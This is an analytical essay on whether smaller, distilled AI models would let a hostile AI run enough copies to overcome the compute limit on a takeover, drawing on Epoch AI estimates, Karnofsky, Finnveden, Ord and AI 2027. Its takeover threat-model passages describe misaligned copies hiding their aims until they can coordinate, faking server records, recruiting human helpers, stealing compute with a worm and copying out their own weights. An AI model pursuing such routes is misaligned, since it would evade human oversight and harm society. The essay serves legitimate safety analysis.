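# Running many smaller AI copies in place of a few large ones, and how far this loosens the compute limit on AI takeover

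## What it costs to run a copy of an AI model

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over society against the wishes of its people. The systems in such scenarios are usually misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend and would reject. One reason to doubt that a takeover could happen is that frontier models, the most capable at a given time, run on expensive chips. A hostile AI could get only a limited number of chips, and so could run only a limited number of copies of itself. The usual reply is that it could run a few strong copies and use the rest of its hardware for a much larger number of smaller, weaker ones. Judging this reply requires knowing what a copy is and which parts of a chip it uses.

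A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training it on text. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. The model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the chip performs roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight it uses. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a fraction of the weights, called the active parameters, so the model can take an enormous amount of memory to store but fairly little compute to run.

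A copy means one continuously running session of a model. A thousand copies can all use the same set of weights, and much of the economics of inference follows from that.

### Memory, arithmetic and batching

A session runs in two stages. In prefill, the chip processes all of the copy's input text at once and stores intermediate results for every token in a working memory, called the KV cache or context memory, so it doesn't have to recompute them. In decoding, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's weights and that copy's context memory for each token. The processors stay busy during prefill but spend most of decoding waiting for data.

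*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware and economics of AI, gives the example of running Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA GB200 chips. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with a trillion parameters, and at four bits per weight it fills 500 gigabytes. The rack's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processors, holds 13.4 terabytes and can deliver 576 terabytes a second. Moving the weights to the processors therefore takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and the rack has to do this at every step of decoding.

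Those 0.87 milliseconds stay the same whether the rack is writing for one copy or for hundreds, so operators use batching, in which the rack writes the next token for many copies in a single pass. Each copy adds only the time to read its own context memory. For a text of 8,000 tokens, that memory is about 280 megabytes and takes about half a microsecond to read. With 870 copies in the batch, each pass takes about 1.3 milliseconds, so the rack produces 870 times as many tokens in about 1.5 times the time it needs for one copy.

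The gain runs out when the arithmetic catches up. For a batch of *B* copies, each reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000, Epoch AI's simplified model gives the time for the whole job in milliseconds as

max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*)

where the left-hand term is arithmetic and the right-hand term is the movement of data. The two are equal at about 869 copies. Below that number the processors sit partly idle while they wait for memory, so another copy costs very little. Above it, another copy only slows the others down. Real racks do worse than this on both counts: when Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic and only about 30% of their rated memory speed.

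Longer texts lower the crossover, from 869 copies to about 130 at 25,000 tokens, because the arithmetic of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows much faster than the text does. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, work with even longer texts. In the coding sessions used for *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a report on a serving test by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. One request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens.

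At Kimi K2.6's rate of about 35 kilobytes per token, a text of 88,000 tokens takes some 3 gigabytes of context memory. Copies can share the model's weights, but they can share context memory only where their texts overlap. Once about 160 copies are running, their context memory takes up as much space as the weights, which limits how much memory smaller weights can save. By Epoch AI's totals, all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, some 3.4 million, could generate about 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the slowest pace Epoch AI allowed, the same chips could run at most about 570 million copies of the same model with the shorter requests and 14 million with the longer ones.

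Estimates of how many AI copies could run therefore leave out a major constraint if they only divide a chip's operations per second by the operations needed per token. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for agents, ranks memory bandwidth and capacity ahead of the links between chips as constraints on inference. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) argues for rating chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents, measured this way, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone.

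### The compute-scarcity argument

The doubt about takeover can now take a more exact form. The compute-scarcity argument has four premises:

1. Taking control from humanity would require a very large amount of skilled labour, in research, hacking, persuasion, logistics and much else.
2. Each copy of a model supplies a bounded amount of that labour in a given time.
3. Each copy needs a share of scarce chips.
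4. A hostile AI would command only part of the world's chips.

If all four hold, there is a limit on the work a hostile AI can do, and that limit may be below what a takeover needs. The limit is the number of chips the AI controls, times the number of copies each chip can run, times the labour each copy supplies.

The scarcity in premise 3 currently exists. Epoch AI found that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025. A newcomer therefore cannot simply order more. There is also evidence for premise 4. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. An AI that had seized all three companies' chips would still have had less than a third of the total.

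Smaller models bear on premise 3 because each copy needs a smaller share of the chips, which raises the middle term of the formula. The chips themselves remain just as scarce. Smaller models may also lower the last term, the labour per copy in premise 2, if a smaller copy does less or worse work than a larger one. The net effect depends on how much weaker the smaller copies are and on whether the labour of many weak copies adds up as simple multiplication implies, which is contested.

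### Estimates of how many copies could run

An early attempt to fill in the formula shows how uncertain the labour term is. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, could deploy on tasks its models could already do. Epoch used press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, an older NVIDIA chip, for running models, and guessed that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. From these figures it estimated 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from ChatGPT's message traffic gave about 20 trillion, and combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion.

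The estimate also depends on how many tokens make a day's work. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and at that rate OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the computing power of the same hardware by a common guess at that of a human brain would have given about 100,000.

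A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarised a new Epoch AI estimate. It counts running sessions without estimating what each one is worth, and it covers the whole world's chips instead of one company's, so the rise from the 2025 figure is not a growth rate. The calculation starts with high-bandwidth memory, because its supply currently limits how many AI chips anyone can build. It converts projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 into a number of chips, expressed as equivalents of NVIDIA's GB300, and multiplies that by the number of copies one GB300 can run at the same time to get the total population of copies.

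Epoch AI estimates that 33 to 171 million copies of frontier models could run, or about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These totals assume that the hardware runs inference around the clock. Some of those chips will be training models instead, and Li and Bye warn that slow data centre construction could delay the use of others. Epoch AI also converts the copies into full-time employees, giving 140 to 720 million for the frontier range and 8 billion for V4 Pro. It counts each copy as 4.2 employees because a copy can work 168 hours a week rather than 40, but this doesn't account for the quality of the work.

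Dividing the smaller model's population by the frontier model's gives the copy ratio, the number of smaller-model copies that fit on the hardware one frontier copy needs. With 171 million frontier copies the ratio is about 11, and with 33 million it is about 58. The spread comes partly from differences among frontier models. In a chart Stewart (2026) published in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 30 to 60 million copies, so its ratio to V4 Pro is between 30 and 60. The 171 million must belong to a frontier model that needs less compute per copy.

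The ratio needs some care because its two halves come from different sources. Li and Bye took the V4 Pro figure from serving benchmarks, in which engineers load real hardware with simulated users and count how many it can keep up with. Nobody outside the developers can run such a test on frontier models, because the weights are secret. Epoch AI lists "agent-hour costs" as another input to the estimate, and the frontier figures very probably rest on those. If these costs are the prices customers pay, they include the developer's profit. A price at twice the true cost of serving would halve the apparent number of frontier copies and double the ratio. The benchmarks may also overstate the V4 Pro figure, because engineers tune hardware for a test more closely than a working service allows. Both errors would raise the ratio, so the true ratio may well be lower than the estimated 11 to 58.

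The AA-AgentPerf benchmark gives a rough sense of how many copies one chip can run. As NVIDIA describes it, testers replay recorded coding sessions and count how many agents a system can run at once while meeting set targets for speed and delay. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a trade-press account, gives 57.5 agents for each GB300 chip and 1.4 for each older H200. If Epoch AI used a figure close to 57.5, the 1.9 billion copies imply about 33 million GB300-equivalents, and the frontier range comes to between one and five copies per chip. The gap between the GB300 and the H200, about 40-fold for the same model, is as large as most of the copy ratios above, so the chips an AI could get would matter about as much as the model it ran on them.

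DeepSeek V4 Pro uses relatively little compute per token, but it is not a small model. SemiAnalysis puts it at roughly 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active for each token. Its arithmetic per token is therefore at or just below the bottom of the range that Epoch AI guessed for GPT-5, 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At four bits per weight, the model fills about 800 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of three GB300 chips, before any copy has context memory. Models small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card or a laptop usually have fewer than 30 billion parameters in total. Stewart calls the figure of nearly 2 billion copies an upper bound, which is true of the models Epoch AI counted. Epoch AI's headline figures did not include a model with 30 billion parameters, and a chip could hold many more copies of one, until context memory filled the space.

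## The case that compute still limits an AI population

People who accept the compute-scarcity argument can doubt that many small copies would be enough for a takeover, even if each copy needs little compute. Everyone else could run small copies too, and would bid against a hostile AI for the same chips. The strongest systems use a great deal of compute on each task, so fewer copies of them can run at once. Some tasks may also be too hard for weak copies, however many there are.

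### Rivals can run small models too

How much power an ability gives depends on what everyone else can do. If OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had existed in 2011, its closest competitors would have been Markov chains, simple programs that pick each word based on the few before it. Anyone with sole access to GPT-3 could probably have made a fortune. Today a business built on GPT-3 would lose its customers to competitors with the same idea and a much better model, even though GPT-3 would work just as well. Small copies of an escaped AI would be in the same position, because they would face large models funded by governments and companies.

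*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a general reason to expect this gap to last. In its model, progress in chips and algorithms raises the performance a developer gets from any given investment in training, so a fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same progress raises the performance that larger budgets buy, so an advance that lets a developer with a small budget match last year's best model usually improves the best model as well.

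Their paper concerns training, but the reasoning also applies to running copies. Suppose a hostile AI controls a share *s* of the world's AI chips and finds a smaller model that lets it run *r* times as many copies. If its opponents, who control the rest, have an equally small model, they can also run *r* times as many, and the AI still has *s*/(1 − *s*) copies for each of theirs. With 30% of the chips, it has 0.43 copies for each of theirs, whether *r* is 1 or 50. This assumes that the opponents use all their chips against the AI, which would mean taking many of them off other work.

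Pilz and colleagues add that even a small lead can bring large gains in zero-sum contests, where one side gains only what the other loses. A trading program with a tiny speed advantage can profit from price gaps that slower programs miss. A struggle for control of society would also be zero-sum, so copies that were only slightly worse than their opponents might lose most of the time.

Lawful companies are already short of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. An escaped AI would probably be poorer than either, and it would have to keep up with the leading developers while hiding from people trying to shut it down. There is mixed evidence on whether the leaders' advantage will last. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) summarised research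 suggesting that models trained and run on modest resources are approaching the best ones, and that further investment may bring only narrow gains. Pilz and colleagues also expect a lead to shrink where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did when programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has defended a version of the relative-ability argument since 2024, when TIME reported his view that institutions with more compute could "check bad actors with less compute". Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, objected that not all large actors are benevolent. Zuckerberg repeated the argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026. He expects police and armed forces to get far more out of the same models than criminals because they will have more compute to run them on. But according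 to the same essay, an AI that improved itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, and if it kept that improvement to itself, it could outweigh everyone else with only a fraction of the world's chips.

A more immediate reply is that a weaker AI can still do enormous damage in fields where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. The strength of this reply depends on whether small models keep dangerous abilities.

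### The price of hosting

An escaped AI would need somewhere to run, and strong models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its published weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026), about three times as much as Kimi K2.6 at four bits per weight. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, according to the technology newsletter *July 2026.3* (nezhar 2026). Most people can use a smaller open-weight model that does what they need, but an AI that had to outcompete other AIs to survive would have less freedom to do so, and the best open-weight models keep getting bigger.

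An AI population would have to pay to rent the chips it runs on. Better-funded companies could use the same models or stronger ones to produce anything it could sell, such as code or text, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of the chips. If the population grew large enough to spend millions of dollars on hardware, it would start to look like a large criminal organisation, which police and cloud companies can notice more easily.

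Compute may also be getting scarcer relative to demand. Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce, for a model of fixed size, grows about 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to supply at current prices would roughly triple every year. Demand would still outgrow supply at the 4.6-fold growth that Li measured in capacity for running agents.

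Epoch AI also estimated the demand if software engineers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at the biggest technology companies. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. About 30 million people work as software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers said they used AI every day. If those daily users matched Apple's or Meta's rate, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with requests of 128,000 tokens.

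These figures are rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the token totals are, and smaller models keep taking over work that used to need large ones. Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to cheaper models that soon match today's best.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks chips will get much more expensive because their rent follows the value of the work they can do (Patel 2026, *Why compute might get 10x+ more expensive in coming years*). If one H100 could run an AI software engineer of human ability, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current wages, about 15 times its price in mid-2026. Short-term rents had already risen more than 40% since February, and Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the short-term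 rate.

Patel doesn't expect supply to catch up soon. He splits the yearly tripling of AI computing power into a factor of 1.4 from denser chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from switching existing production lines from other chips to AI chips. The gains from switching start to run out around the end of 2027, when AI chips will already take up most of the leading production lines. A developer without revenue would then find it very hard to outbid the companies with the best models, and an escaped AI would be in a similar position.

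High rents would also be a reason not to use weak copies at all. Patel writes that at $20 an hour for an H100, it would be "extremely costly and stupid to use a weaker, less efficient model", because the weaker model needs more computing to get the same result. Suppose a weak model needs three chip-hours for a job that a strong one finishes in one, and the strong model's owner adds a $10 fee. At $2 per chip-hour, the weak model costs $6 and the strong one $12, but at $20 the weak model costs $60 and the strong one $30. An AI running its own weights would pay no fee, so for jobs like this the strong model would be the better choice at any rent.

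The larger model saves compute only on jobs where the smaller one wastes it. On easy jobs, where both need about the same number of tokens, the smaller model still uses less compute. Patel, who gave himself two hours to write the post, offers no measurements of how often each case arises. He expects compute to become cheap again eventually, once robots can build chips from raw materials.

An AI could steal computing power instead of buying or renting it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a research prototype of a computer worm that ran an open-weight model on machines it had broken into. How many copies an AI could run this way depends on whether it could set them up outside its developer's control, and on what the machines it could reach are able to run.

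### More computing per task, fewer copies

Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, developers have improved their best systems partly by having them reason at length before they answer, which uses more inference. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that if a model needed 100 times as much inference for each task, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks, reducing millions of copies to tens of thousands.

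Ord notes that the loss could also show up as lower speed. Amodei put the speed of current systems at 10 to 100 times that of a person, so a hundredfold slowdown would leave them between a tenth of human speed and human speed. Either way, the population does a hundredth as much work in a day.

Ord's earlier essay on the subject, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), includes a rule of thumb for how much extra inference is worth. It compares it with pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text:

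effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, using 100 times the inference compute improves a model about as much as using 25 times the pre-training compute.

Suppose 30 copies of a smaller model fit on the hardware of one frontier copy, and the smaller model had a tenth of the frontier model's pre-training. Under the rule, the smaller model would need about 27 times as much inference on each task to match the frontier model, so the 30 copies together would do about as much work as one frontier copy. Ord's later report puts ten times the inference at 3 to 10 times the pre-training, so the 30 copies would do the work of between a quarter of a frontier copy and three frontier copies. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas, partly because extra reasoning helps far more with some tasks, such as mathematics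 and programming, than with others.

Heavy use of inference could also slow the growth of an AI population. If a copy earns more than the rent on its compute, it can pay for another copy, which can pay for more. But each further tenfold increase in inference may raise the cost of a task by up to ten times, and Ord thinks the first systems with human-level ability might for a while cost more than the people they could replace. Stealing a model's weights would also be worth less, because the thief would still have to pay to run the model, as would an AI that copied its own weights out of its developer's data centre.

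Developers can avoid using some of this compute by training a faster model to reproduce the answers that a slower one reached by long reasoning, so the key question is how much ability this distillation loses. Ord also allows that inference could make a few hard tasks more dangerous, because someone who wanted only a handful of answers, for instance about a biological weapon, could use a lot of compute on each.

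### Tasks that numbers may not reach

The last part of the case is that a takeover would include tasks that no copy has any chance of doing, and even a billion copies would fail at those. Running more copies helps when each one has some chance of success. For example, if each copy has one chance in a thousand of finding a flaw in a piece of software, a few thousand copies will probably find it.

Pilz and colleagues give some reason to expect capability thresholds. They distinguish a model's performance, measured by scores such as its error rate, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the real world. Performance improves smoothly as developers add compute, but a capability can appear quite suddenly. For example, language models went from failing at three-digit addition to doing it well with only a small increase in training, and models below a certain size struggle to write a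 coherent sentence. Pilz and colleagues add that most of these thresholds are steep slopes and not sudden jumps, so a model slightly below one may still succeed occasionally.

Extra computing can also stop helping a single model. In 2025 Ord wrote that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau, so a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Researchers have been raising the plateau quickly. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model at the time, but this took new research.

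Clark describes a more recent example, in which researchers from several universities and institutes gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, along with plenty of resources. The agents could do the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, mainly because the experiments were poorly motivated and contributed nothing new. The agents had settled on a narrow approach very early and struggled to abandon it when it wasn't working. Two papers are a very small sample. Clark also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, where answers are much easier to check than the quality of a research paper. Someone who believes in thresholds would credit that success to a stronger model and would not expect more copies of a weaker one to have matched it.

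The usual reply is that an AI population could use a few strong copies for the hard steps and weak copies for everything else. Whether this works depends on how many steps are hard and whether the weak copies can recognize them.

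## The case that smaller models remove much of the limit

The opposing case starts from the fact that running a model takes much less computation than training it. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. He assumed that a developer would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations to train the first model able to do any job a person can do remotely, and that each copy would need about 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

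Karnofsky expected the population to grow from there, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and could find ways to run models on less compute. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's chips could run fewer copies of frontier models than even Karnofsky's starting figure, so a population that large would need a model that takes less compute to run.

Karnofsky also noted that a developer could run fewer copies of a larger version or more copies of a smaller one, and he expected total output to be at least as high. An AI would pick small copies only for work where they got more done per chip, so having the choice can't leave it worse off. This partly answers Patel's point that weak copies waste expensive chips, since an AI that noticed the waste could switch back to strong ones. The argument doesn't show how much the choice would help.

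### Who would pay for the chips

The fourth premise of the compute-scarcity argument is that a hostile AI would control only part of the world's chips. Karnofsky thought humans would probably do most of the work of creating a huge AI population, because it would be profitable. Misaligned copies could behave well at companies around the world until they had a chance to act together. Meanwhile, some could set up a base safe from shutdown, perhaps by persuading people to rent servers for them or by faking the records of what a company's servers were doing.

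If people instead limited human-level AI to a small part of the world's chips, the rest would be available to any AI that escaped. A single copy could break into a few servers, recruit some human helpers and start making money to rent more servers.

Readers of Karnofsky's essay raised two good objections. The first is that people who saw a takeover coming would have a strong shared reason to fight it, unlike the factions in a civil war. The second is that AIs from different developers might not cooperate, and if they didn't, the billions of copies at work in the economy wouldn't form one population. Karnofsky thought cooperation was reasonably likely if developers trained their models in very similar ways.

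### Many mediocre AIs before smart ones

Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, showed in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) why larger models should come with more copies. The calculation uses the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule of thumb by which developers train a model on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. Suppose a model has *p* parameters and uses *k* operations per parameter for each token, so that running it costs *kp* per token. Training costs about three times as much per token as running, and it covers 20*p* tokens, which makes 60*kp*² in total. If training takes *N* seconds, the same chips can afterwards produce

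(60*kp*² / *N*) / *kp* = 60*p* / *N*

tokens a second. A model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to run, so the chips that trained it can produce ten times as many tokens.

Finnveden then imagined a year-long training run on a quarter of the AI chips that existed at the time. It would produce a model with about 11 trillion parameters, and the same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens a second, enough to run roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Finnveden added that distillation and lower precision would raise the number of copies further. He thought a quarter of all chips was probably too high a share, partly because many chips lack the memory for such a large model. Memory is less of a limit for smaller models, which fit on more kinds of chip.

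With so many copies, AI could contribute more to AI research than people do even while each token was worth less than a second of a human researcher's thought. The copies would make up for this by thinking for a long time, dividing work into small pieces, or producing many answers and picking the best. Finnveden found this somewhat encouraging because people can check a mediocre AI's work more easily than a brilliant one's.

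All this depends on an assumption in one of the post's footnotes, that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, Finnveden wrote, humans would dominate AI research until AIs "finally 'get it'" and then pull far ahead. The post therefore doesn't rebut the view that AIs must cross a capability threshold first. It also came out before reasoning models, which Ord thinks could reduce the number of copies a hundredfold. But a model that reasons at length or tries a problem many times is doing much of what Finnveden described, so the remaining copies may do some of the mediocre thinking that the lost copies would have done.

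The pseudonymous writer devrandom made a similar calculation for a real model in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024). Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 24,000 H100 chips. Running this model, one H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens a second, so at 40 tokens a second per copy the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. A commenter objected that the chips would run out of memory long before they ran out of processing power. If human-level AI needed 100 trillion parameters, and each copy's context memory took up 1% as much space as the weights, a million copies would need about ten million chips. This objection is strongest against very large models, so it is also a reason for an AI to use small ones.

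The post also argues that copies with identical weights should cooperate better than people do, because an improvement to one can go straight to all the others. An AI that mixed large and small models would lose some of this advantage, since a weight update for one model doesn't fit a model of a different size.

### A cheap model beside a strong one

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined how a developer might use strong and cheap models together. Their scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company leading the race to build superhuman AI. When they wrote it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

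In the online version of the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in the spring of 2027. Together they match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Some of those copies may be smaller or specialised models that Agent-3 hands parts of its work to. In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper, and still better than the company's typical employee. OpenBrain made it by distillation so that serving customers wouldn't take too much compute from its own research. When outside testers train Agent-3-mini further on public data about biological weapons, it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making them.

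However, the model that turns against its makers is Agent-4, not the cheap model. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility and will let it design its own successor. So the scenario fits Karnofsky's idea that a developer would supply the chips, but it doesn't have many weak copies carrying out a takeover. Adding copies also has limited benefit in the scenario. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 speed up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms only fourfold, because other parts of the research, such as running experiments, become bottlenecks.

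The copy counts come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario. Dean expected the leading company to have 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, and to use 6% of its share to run AI researchers. He assumed its best model would shrink from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027, because AI researchers would find much more efficient algorithms and use distillation heavily. The company would go from running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second to running 600,000 at 430.

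Total output therefore rises about 3.7-fold. Memory bandwidth for running these copies grows 2.5-fold over the same period, so making the model five times smaller accounts for only about a 1.5-fold gain. Dean also expected the model to become far more capable as it shrank, so the company never has to give up capability to run more copies. A hostile AI without such advances would face a much harder choice between capability and the number of copies.

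### Diminishing returns at the frontier

Small copies would be more dangerous if small models were catching up with large ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a mathematical reason to expect that. They measure a model by its loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next token of a text. If a developer spends *C* operations on training, the best loss it can reach is roughly

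*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7, so each further increase buys less improvement.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leading company, whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every new model. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The leader pulls ahead at first, but the gap in loss shrinks as both approach the floor. With their numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 after ten, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much. Under an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap peaks at about ten years.

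People who only want to run a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of model a user can run for a fixed price per token grows ninefold a year. Under the Chinchilla laws, a model ten times larger is trained with 100 times as much compute, so the user's model improves very quickly until it matches the best one available.

Their data only partly support this. The best commercial model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had been closing in on the best overall in a test of academic knowledge. But when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. This weakens the argument, because an AI trying to hide on ordinary computers needs a model with few parameters, and a company can sell access to a very large model at a low price.

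A small difference in loss can still matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues found that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row, which describes most of what a takeover would involve. They are also unsure that their model holds when developers train AIs by trial and error or on data that other AIs generated, and developers now rely heavily on both methods. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy explains in its brief on the paper that an opponent whose compute keeps growing may keep pulling ahead in a competitive game, at least until both sides play almost perfectly.

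*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) applies the same reasoning to inference. Using more inference on a single task soon has diminishing returns by some measures, including METR's estimate of the longest tasks a model can complete. The paper contrasts this with keeping the inference per task fixed and doing more tasks. If each extra task is worth about as much as the last, twice the chips do twice the useful work, however similar the models are. Convergence would therefore help each of a hostile AI's copies match an opponent's copy, but the side with more chips would still have more copies.

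### Where the two sides part

Someone who accepts the compute-scarcity argument and someone who rejects it could agree on every chip count so far. They would still disagree about six questions:

1. **How much ability does a model lose when a developer shrinks it?** If distillation and lower precision cost little, the copy ratio is close to a real gain in labour. If they cost a lot, each copy needs more attempts and the gain shrinks or disappears.
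2. **Do dangerous skills survive?** A small model could do well on school-style tests and still be poor at hacking or at copying itself to new machines, which researchers test separately.
3. **Can numbers replace ability?** Finnveden's argument needs the answer to be yes for most work. A weaker yes might be enough if a few strong copies could handle the hard steps and direct the rest.
4. **Could an AI make the smaller copies itself?** In *AI 2027* the developer makes Agent-3-mini, with its own chips and staff. An escaped AI would have to do this in secret or take a model that someone else had already released.
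5. **Would the smaller copies share its aims?** A billion copies that simply obeyed their users would do nothing for a takeover, and might help to stop one.
6. **Where would they run?** Small models could use home computers and phones that frontier models can't, but those machines are slow, and their owners can switch them off.

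## How distillation makes a smaller model, and what it loses

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. The student starts as an ordinary small model and learns from examples of the teacher's outputs, without receiving any of its weights. In published results, students several times smaller than their teachers keep most of the skill at mathematics and programming that the training covered. They hold far fewer facts, and they tend to do worse on tasks the training left out.

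### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students to match all of the teacher's probabilities as well as the right answer. They worked with networks that recognised images and speech, but the method carries over to text. They computed the probability of option *i* from its logit *z*ᵢ as

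*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The temperature *T* is normally 1. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, and the text so far reads "The capital of Australia is". The teacher's logits are 10 for "Canberra", 5 for "Sydney" and 0 for "banana".

| | Canberra | Sydney | banana |
|---|---|---|---|
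| Right answer alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher, *T* = 1 | 99.3% | 0.67% | 0.005% |
| Teacher, *T* = 5 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The teacher's probabilities, or soft targets, show the student that Sydney is a much better guess than banana, because Sydney is an Australian city. The right answer alone gives the student no information about the two wrong ones. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good classifier is far more likely to mistake for a garbage truck than for a carrot.

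Now compare two students that both give Canberra 99.3%. One has the same logits as the teacher, and the other has the logits for Sydney and banana swapped. If the developer scores them against the right answer alone, both have a loss of 0.007. Against the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 5, the student that ranks Sydney second has a loss of 0.83 and the other has 0.99. At a temperature of 1, the gap is only 0.03, because the probabilities of the wrong answers are too small to affect the loss much.

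These losses are cross-entropies: for target probabilities *p* and student probabilities *q*, *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ. Hinton and colleagues combined two of them:

loss = *w* × *T*² × *H*(teacher at *T*, student at *T*) + (1 − *w*) × *H*(right answer, student at 1)

Raising the temperature to *T* weakens the training signal from the soft targets by a factor of about *T*², so their part of the loss is multiplied by *T*² to compensate. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a small weight on the right answer generally gave the best results.

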